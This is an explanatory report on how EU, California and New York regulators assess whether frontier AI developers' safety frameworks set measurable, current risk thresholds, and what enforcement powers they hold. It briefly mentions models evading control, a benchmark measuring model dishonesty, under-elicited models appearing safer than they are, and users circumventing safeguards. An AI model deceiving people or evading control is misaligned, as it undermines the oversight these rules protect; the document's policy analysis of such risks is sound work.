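# How regulators check that AI developers' safety frameworks set measurable thresholds and stay up to date

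## What a safety framework is and what a regulator has to check

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, sets out how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train further or to release. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most developers name a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They test their models for the abilities that would make those dangers real, and commit to stronger protection or a halt once a model has those abilities.

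Developers began to publish these policies voluntarily in 2023. The policies have had legal force in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Regulators in both places have to judge a company by a standard the company wrote, so they must check whether the standard is adequate before they check whether the company has met it.

### From the feared harm to the safeguard

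*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a framework into four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The central rule in a framework is that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level.

The feared harm is an attack with a pathogen that causes mass deaths. The developer needs a threat model, which is a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to this harm. In the usual account, a person with some scientific training and bad intentions lacks the skill to make a weapon and uses the AI model to make up for it.

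A developer uses a threat model to identify which ability to worry about, and a capability threshold to set how much of it is too much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the developers' thresholds. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level if the model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done without the model, using the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle with laboratory equipment and no human help.

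Other developers set different thresholds, so the same model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set the threshold at whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy such weapons. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set it at extra expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources.

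Developers can't observe such an ability directly, so they need evaluations. The evaluations METR describes include long-form biology questions, on which developers compare a model's accuracy with that of experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Anthropic also tested how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do. If they prompt a model badly or don't give it useful tools, it will look safer than it is.

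Next the developer has to choose a trigger level, the test result at which it will act. Stelling and colleagues argue for a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. Google has used one in its cyber tests. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold", which is set below the capability threshold.

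Finally, a framework sets out safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it. Others limit what users can get from the model, through refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access. When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must have safeguards in place before deploying it and suitable security while developing it. At the Critical level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

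Developers have already followed this chain. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Thresholds often don't specify how to treat an inconclusive result, and in these cases the developers treated it as a reason for caution.

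Frameworks contain more than thresholds. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on dangerous use | 12 |
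| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Effort to find a model's real ability | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

METR checked only whether each element was present, not its quality. Even so, three of the twelve developers (Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA) had no capability thresholds in METR's sense, although all twelve had a provision for updating. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a framework contains capability thresholds, even though they are its central part.

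### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI published its own safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further mitigation, to explain how they chose them, and to state what they will do when a model reaches one (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The UK government stressed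 in its announcement that, in the extreme case, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The deadline led more developers to publish frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of every framework, and its dates show that five developers had published one by the end of 2024 and seven more did so between 3 and 17 February 2025. The total was still twelve in Zhu's September 2026 count: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

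Some of the companies without a framework signed the commitments at Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed six such signatories in December 2025, among them the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published a framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai has since helped to write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a general guide for models whose weights anyone can download. It sets out "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning, but as guidance for the whole field it does not serve as a company's commitment about its own models.

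Legislators then built on the developers' frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to keep a framework and send it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish one (DLA Piper, 2025). The California legislature explained in the bill that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of legal rules and cases).

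### Why regulators work from documents that developers wrote

Governments have considered something close to setting the thresholds themselves, which would seem more natural than having companies set them. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues could still cite a United Nations scientific panel on the urgent need for such thresholds.

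One obstacle is that developers know more about their models than regulators do. The developer has the unreleased model, the test results and the staff who know how thoroughly they tested it, and few governments can match this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. The assessment uses public information and covers national readiness in general, so it is only indirect evidence about any one regulator, but it is consistent with governments setting up regulators before those regulators can run the tests themselves.

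Another obstacle is how quickly safety frameworks change. By Zhu's count, Anthropic issued nine labelled versions of its policy in less than three years, and few legislatures could amend a statute that often. A California State Assembly committee analysis of Senate Bill 53 made the general point that AI regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) likewise expects developers to update their risk management regularly as models gain new abilities.

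Experts also disagree about what legislators should write. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found some common ground among its participants, but they disagreed about what companies should do after breaching a threshold. They were also split over thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Outsiders can verify such a threshold fairly easily, but developers can game it and it soon becomes outdated. Participants widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. In line with this view, the EU and California use compute to determine which models or developers the rules cover, but let developers define what level of ability is dangerous.

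A company that sells models has an interest in setting thresholds that its next product will not cross, or in wording them so loosely that nobody can tell whether it has. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. Such wording may reflect honest caution about an immature science, but a regulator who accepts it has little to enforce.

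### The four questions

A regulator who receives a framework therefore has four things to find out.

- **Are the thresholds measurable?** Two competent evaluators with the same model and the same results should reach the same verdict on whether it has crossed the line.
- **Are they adequate for today's models?** The thresholds should track the abilities that could lead to severe harm, trigger early enough, and call for safeguards that are strong enough.
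- **Are they kept current?** The developer should have a way of noticing that its models, tests or threat models have changed, and should revise the framework when they have.
- **Are they followed?** The developer should run the tests it promised, at the time it promised, and act on the results.

All four have roots in the Seoul commitments. The companies accepted there that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and they promised to explain changes of approach in public updates. They also promised to say how outsiders take part in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and "their adherence to that framework". A framework is adequate if it fits the developer's models at a given date, and it is current if the developer regularly revises it to restore that fit. A framework written last month may be adequate even if the developer has no working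 procedure for revising it. An old framework is not necessarily out of date. Zhu's collection holds only one labelled version for five of the twelve developers, but that alone does not show whether those five frameworks still fit.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a developer has two thresholds for biological risk and must restrict access to any model that crosses either one. A model crosses threshold A when it correctly answers 70% of a fixed set of 400 virology questions. It crosses threshold B when it gives "significant help" to an untrained person trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

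Threshold A is measurable because anyone with the questions, the answer key and an agreed way of running the model can repeat the test and get nearly the same score. It may well be inadequate, because an exam tests knowledge, and most novices may fail at the hands-on laboratory work instead. A model that scores 65% could still coach someone through a step they would otherwise have failed. The threshold can also become outdated. If the best models scored 40% when the developer wrote it and every new model now scores above 90%, the test no longer distinguishes between new models, and a developer that has set no higher level has no further trigger.

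Threshold B has the opposite fault. It targets the right danger and remains useful as exam scores rise, but it does not say how large an effect counts as significant. Suppose the developer runs a trial with a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, and 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 31 of 100 succeed with it. The developer's staff might call the eleven-point difference insignificant while an outside evaluator calls it significant. The developer could fix this by specifying a figure, such as ten points in a trial of at least 200 people, but it would then have to defend the choice of ten and run a trial that takes far more time and money than a set of exam questions.

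Real frameworks contain thresholds of both kinds. OpenAI's "meaningful" and DeepMind's "severe scale" are close to B. Magic, a developer of coding models, tied its trigger to a score of 50% on a programming benchmark, which is close to A. xAI also had a rule close to A until June 2026. It would accept a model for deployment if the model's rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK stayed below 50%. That threshold is measurable, but a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have met it.

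Whether the developer follows its thresholds is a separate question, but their wording limits what a regulator can prove. If the invented developer's model scores 74% on the virology questions and goes on sale without restrictions, the developer has broken its own rule, and the regulator can use the score as evidence. If the developer releases the model after the trial with novices, it only has to argue that eleven points are not significant, and the regulator will have a hard time showing a breach.

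## What the law requires of thresholds and updates

The California and New York laws require a developer to describe its thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice also sets conditions that the thresholds must meet. If the invented developer with the "significant help" threshold had signed the Code, the AI Office could object that the threshold is too vague to measure. In California or New York, the attorney general would have to show that the developer broke its own rule or made a false statement about it.

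### Article 55 and the choice to sign the Code

The EU's rules on thresholds all rest on Article 55 of the AI Act, which does not contain the word "threshold". It applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's name for the most advanced models. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the two duties most relevant here. A developer must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives its wording as unchanged since adoption.

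Developers could try to meet such general duties in many ways. The article's second paragraph, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, lets them rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard written for use with the Act. A developer that complies with the standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers. A developer that uses neither the code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

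The Code carries less legal weight than a standard would. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a developer had followed the Code but still breached Article 55. The benefits to signatories are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they used other methods.

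Seven of the twelve developers with published frameworks are on the Commission's list of signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers frameworks. Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic are not on the list, although the Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear.

Signatories include Cohere, whose framework had no capability thresholds, and Mistral, which had not published a full framework by July 2026. By signing, each company promised the AI Office a framework with measurable tiers if it has a model in the systemic-risk class.

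Meta has not promised to follow the Code. If it places a model of this class on the EU market, it has the same duty under Article 55 but isn't bound by the Code's conditions on thresholds. It could argue to the Commission that a different method of controlling risk is adequate. The Commission would probably compare that method with the Code, which it has already accepted as adequate, but Article 55 doesn't require this comparison.

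The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for models that were already on the market. An older model may therefore stay on sale without risk of fines while its successor is already subject to them.

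### What a framework must contain

Measure 1.1 of the Code lists what a signatory has to put in its framework. Besides a high-level description of how it assesses and reduces risk, the developer must include:

- the trigger points at which it will run lighter tests between full assessments, which it may set by time, training compute, stage of development or breadth of access;
- its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers;
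- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work;
- how it will update the framework.

The developer must supply "a description and justification" of the trigger points and the acceptance criteria, so a regulator can demand the reasoning behind a figure as well as the figure itself. If the invented developer restricts any model that correctly answers 70% of its virology questions, it has to explain why danger starts at 70% rather than 60%. It would need evidence linking test scores to what novices can do in a laboratory, which it may not have.

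The AI Office receives the framework but doesn't approve it. The developer must "confirm" its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model of this class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Code's glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has received the required approvals under the applicable governance procedures, which are the company's own. Under Measure 1.4, the developer must then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days.

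Those deadlines leave little time for review before a release, so in most cases the AI Office will be judging a threshold for a model that people are already using. A developer may confirm its framework two weeks before launching a model and send it to the AI Office one week before the launch. The model report, which applies the framework to the particular model, isn't due until the model goes on the market. Samwald and colleagues allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

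### What counts as an acceptable threshold

Measure 4.1 contains the Code's substantive rules on thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. For each systemic risk that a developer identifies, it must define "appropriate" tiers that satisfy three conditions:

- The developer defines them in terms of model capabilities. It may add propensities (what a model tends to do), risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
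- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The Code specifies four risks for every developer: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer must write tiers for these risks, even if it argues that they are too complicated for tiers. For other risks, it may use other criteria only if tiers aren't suitable.

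Each condition would rule out something that developers have written or could write. For instance, xAI's former rule on the MASK benchmark was measurable, but it used a rate of dishonesty, which is a propensity. Under the Code, developers may use propensities only in addition to capabilities, so the rule would not have qualified as a tier on its own, even with a threshold much stricter than 50%.

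Measure 4.1's requirement that tiers be measurable is meant to exclude wording such as "significant help", but the measure gives no test of measurability. Measure 3.4 also allows developers to express risk estimates as qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could therefore argue that a qualitative tier is measurable if trained experts can agree on when a model has reached it. The AI Office could reply that the Code requires tiers, but not estimates, to be measurable, so a tier needs something firmer than a label. The text supports the AI Office's reading better, but it doesn't specify how much agreement between evaluators is enough.

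Because at least one tier must remain unreached, a developer has to update its framework whenever a model reaches the top tier, however recently it last revised the framework. When the invented developer's model scores 74% on the virology questions, it passes the only level set for that test, so the developer must define a higher one to remain compliant. Similarly, if a signatory's framework has two levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, it needs a further level above Critical once a model reaches Critical.

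The wording doesn't control where the new tier goes. A developer whose model scores 74% could set the next tier at 99% and satisfy it, although a great deal of dangerous ability might lie between the two. To object, the AI Office would have to rely on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, or on the duty to justify how the use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. A tier at 99% would be hard to defend on either ground. But the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the AI Office would be testing the developer's reasoning rather than checking the tier against an official limit.

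### The safety margin

A developer must also apply its tiers with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give examples of each: a model may become more capable after the assessment, evaluators may have failed to draw out its full ability, and users may find ways round the safeguards.

The Code sets no size for the margin, but it lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things the margin should take into account. A regulator might therefore check the margin against the developer's own history. Suppose the invented developer's records show that outside testers have repeatedly got up to six percentage points more out of its models than its own staff did. With a threshold of 70%, it should act at a measured score of 64%, before allowing for better tools or further training. If it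 measures 66% and treats the model as safely below the threshold, the AI Office can use those records to object. The developer must give details of the margin in its model report.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* interprets the rule on tiers as pre-commitment, because companies must decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable instead of using their discretion around the time of deployment. Developers do have to set the tiers in advance, but the article overstates how much the rule restricts them. A model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable if it has the safeguards attached to that tier, and the developer judges whether those safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The developer can also change the tier if it records the change and the reason.

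Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must take steps before it proceeds. These include better safeguards, restrictions on access and, where necessary, keeping the model off the market or recalling it. The signatory must then repeat the assessment. This duty applies to models still in development as well as those ready for release.

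### How a framework must change

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". Every update must include a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A signatory that raised its threshold from 70% to 85% without explanation would breach the Code, even if 85% were the better figure.

The developer must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, counted from when it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues name several such grounds, including safeguards that are losing their effect, models that have gained materially different abilities, and serious incidents or near misses that point to unacceptable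 risk. Another is a material change in how the company develops its models that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable.

Near misses count even when they involve another company's model, as long as that model is similar. If a competitor discovered that a common safeguard against biological misuse had stopped working, a developer with the same safeguard would have to consider whether its framework was still adequate, without waiting for the annual review.

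The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the developer examines whether its processes fit the risks from its models as it builds, sells and uses them now and expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must list every departure from the framework since the last assessment, such as skipping a promised test, and give the reasons. If those departures could recur, or if it needs new measures to keep to the framework, it must write a plan to correct the problem.

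The developer carries out this assessment itself. Measure 1.4 requires it to send the AI Office its framework and any updates, but not the result of the assessment. If the developer concludes that nothing needs to change, it has no update to send, and the AI Office may not learn how it reached that conclusion. The AI Office can find out by asking, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show their adherence on request. A regulator that wants to know whether frameworks stay current should therefore routinely request the assessments, especially from developers that haven't issued a new version.

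Model reports follow a shorter cycle. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Each report must name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has reason to update the report and may also have reason to reassess the framework. The AI Office can therefore use the reports to see when a yearly framework review is coming too late.

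The public sees less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A threshold that looks vague in the published summary may therefore be more precise in the version the AI Office receives.

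### What the AI Office can do about a bad threshold

The AI Office's powers range from asking questions to imposing fines. It doesn't have to work through them in order, but some of the stronger powers depend on steps it has already taken.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand the documents that a developer drew up under the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It would ask the developer whose threshold is "significant help" for its justification of that threshold, the full data from the trial with novices, and the latest framework assessment. It might also ask who decided that eleven points was insignificant, and whether they did so before or after seeing the result.

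Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model, or have it tested, to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* lists the conditions. To assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information from its Article 91 requests is insufficient. To investigate systemic risk, it doesn't need to have requested information first, and it may act in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports it. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

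The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Blue Note Logic's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the rule that lets the Commission request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software send it queries) or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Office could check a developer's score of 66% by running the same questions with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities. A threshold that depends on a trial with novices would be harder to check, even with full access.

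*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to change what it is doing where this is "necessary and appropriate". It lists three kinds of request. One is for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. Oddly, this item leaves out Article 55, so, taken literally, the Commission can't use it to make a developer rewrite a safety threshold.

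Under the same article, the Commission may ask the developer to implement mitigation measures, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the most drastic measure, yet the article does not expressly require an evaluation first. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary and appropriate, and a vague threshold alone would rarely be enough.

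A negotiated outcome seems more likely. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. For example, a developer could offer to restrict access whenever its trial shows a gain of ten points or more. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer would be legally held to a precise threshold that the Commission had not written itself.

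Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to comply with an Article 91 request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring an Article 93 measure, and refusing access for an evaluation.

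The 3% figure exceeds €15 million when turnover is above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The grounds for fines also fill most of the gap in Article 93, because they include breaches of the Act's relevant provisions, and Article 55 is one of these. The Commission can't use the first item in Article 93 to order a better threshold, but it can fine a developer whose thresholds are so poor that it has failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

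The Commission can fine a developer for infringing Article 55, but not for breaching the Code alone. A signatory whose tiers aren't measurable can't cite the Code as evidence that it complies, but it may argue that it met the duty in some other way. The Code's detailed conditions make that argument harder, particularly for a company that promised to follow them.

### California's duty to describe and comply

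Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a developer's safety framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes on that list how the developer "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk".

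California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds but, unlike the EU's rules, does not require those thresholds to be measurable, include a level not yet reached or carry a safety margin. The hypothetical developer would meet the duty by writing that it restricts any model that gives an untrained person significant help, and that a committee of its staff decides when help is significant. This is enough because the description is true and covers the required subject.

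The law constrains developers more once they have a framework. According to a legislative analysis by the California Legislature, a developer must also comply with its framework and publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available. The report describes the developer's risk assessments and whether the model reached any of the stated risk thresholds. Outsiders can therefore compare the developer's claims about a model with the framework it published beforehand.

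The act requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". This is a little weaker than the annual update described in a summary by the law firm ZwillGen (2025), because a developer that reviews its thresholds and leaves them all in place has complied. If it does make a material change, the act as signed gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act has no equivalent of the Code's early assessment after a near miss, and it doesn't require a developer to list the occasions on which it broke its own rules.

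The Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes. The act as signed capped these at $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the act's heavier duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's ceiling for the same company is about fifteen times as high, and it rises with company size.

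### New York's version

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a court could have found a model too dangerous even if it met every threshold in the developer's framework. The legislature then repealed and replaced that text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) describes much of the new wording as similar to California's, with several provisions kept from the original. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

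The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes in detail" how it "handles" the listed subjects. "Handles" is slightly more demanding than California's "approaches". One subject is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds "may" have several tiers, so a developer can use a single tier.

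The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

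The bill requires a developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a framework that described none would probably violate it, but the bill doesn't make a badly chosen threshold a violation. Suppose a developer promised to act only when a model could design and release a pandemic virus unaided. An attorney general could argue that this threshold doesn't identify catastrophic risk as the law defines it, because a much less capable model could contribute to fifty deaths. The developer would have the better argument, because it has described the threshold it uses.

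The bill requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, change them "as appropriate", and publish any material modification with a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer revisits it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If a developer writes that it will revise its biological threshold whenever a new model outscores human experts, it has to do so, though it can avoid this obligation by not naming any such criteria.

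Developers may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the law, but the bill doesn't automatically give the office the unredacted framework. The office may write rules, and the New York State Senate lists "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" among the reporting requirements the office may consider. The bill does entitle the office to confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models.

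New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply if a developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Private parties can't sue under the act. The ban on false statements doesn't apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would probably protect the invented developer if its staff sincerely called eleven points insignificant and some experts would agree.

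### Who can reject a threshold

Only EU law lets a regulator reject a threshold because it is inadequate. The Commission can find that a developer with poor thresholds has failed in its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and can fine it. If the developer has signed the Code, the Commission can also cite the Code's requirements that tiers be appropriate and measurable. But the Commission has no express power to approve thresholds in advance or to write replacements.

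California's and New York's attorneys general can punish a developer for a missing or incomplete framework, a false statement about it, or a breach of it, but not for choosing a bad threshold and keeping to it. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because the state can enforce a precise threshold.

| | EU, signatory of the Code | EU, non-signatory | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) |
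|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the threshold** | Developer, subject to the Code's conditions | Developer, if it uses thresholds at all | Developer | Developer |
| **Must it be measurable?** | Yes | Not expressly; the Commission assesses the developer's method as a whole | No | No |
| **What forces an update** | A model reaching the top tier, or an assessment that finds the framework out of date; assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | No fixed rule; a continuing duty to assess and mitigate risk | Yearly review, with an update "as appropriate" | Yearly review, with an update "as appropriate" |
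| **Published reasons for changes** | Changelog goes to the AI Office; the public may see only a summary | No fixed rule | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | Yes, within 30 days of a material change |
| **Who sees the full text** | AI Office, within five business days | AI Office, on request | Developer; the public version may have redactions | Developer, unless the state office makes a rule requiring the text |
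| **Who can punish, and how much** | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission: the same | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| **Can it punish an inadequate threshold?** | Yes, as a breach of Article 55 | Yes, as a breach of Article 55 | No | No |

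## Reading the text: what graded comparisons of frameworks found

The easiest check a regulator can make is to read a framework and compare it with a list of what a good one should contain. This requires no access to the model and no help from the developer. Outside researchers have done it for all twelve published frameworks and found them especially weak on measurable thresholds, which the EU's Code requires.

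### How an assessor scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, scoring each framework on 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew the criteria from a proposal by Siméon Campos and others for adapting practices in aviation, nuclear power and finance to frontier AI. The study groups the criteria under four components of a framework, from identifying risks to governing the process, and each component counts for a quarter of the total score.

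Each criterion has a checklist. For one criterion, the assessor looks for a risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept, in each area of danger. The developer can state it as a number, such as deaths for biological weapons or economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario. The assessor then chooses one of seven scores. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly complete treatments. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

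Meta's result shows how the scores combine. Meta got 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words, 10% for attaching probabilities to it and 0% for expressing it entirely in numbers, an average of 28%. Its overall score for risk tolerance was lower, at 22%, because a fifth of that score depends on explaining how the tolerance was chosen, and Meta got 0% for that. It scored 29% for its thresholds, safeguard targets and rules for halting, which carry more weight. These two scores combined to give 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, and the average of Meta's four components was 21%.

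One researcher scored the first three components and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers. This kind of review catches mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people scoring separately would agree, because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a developer or regulator can dispute any of them.

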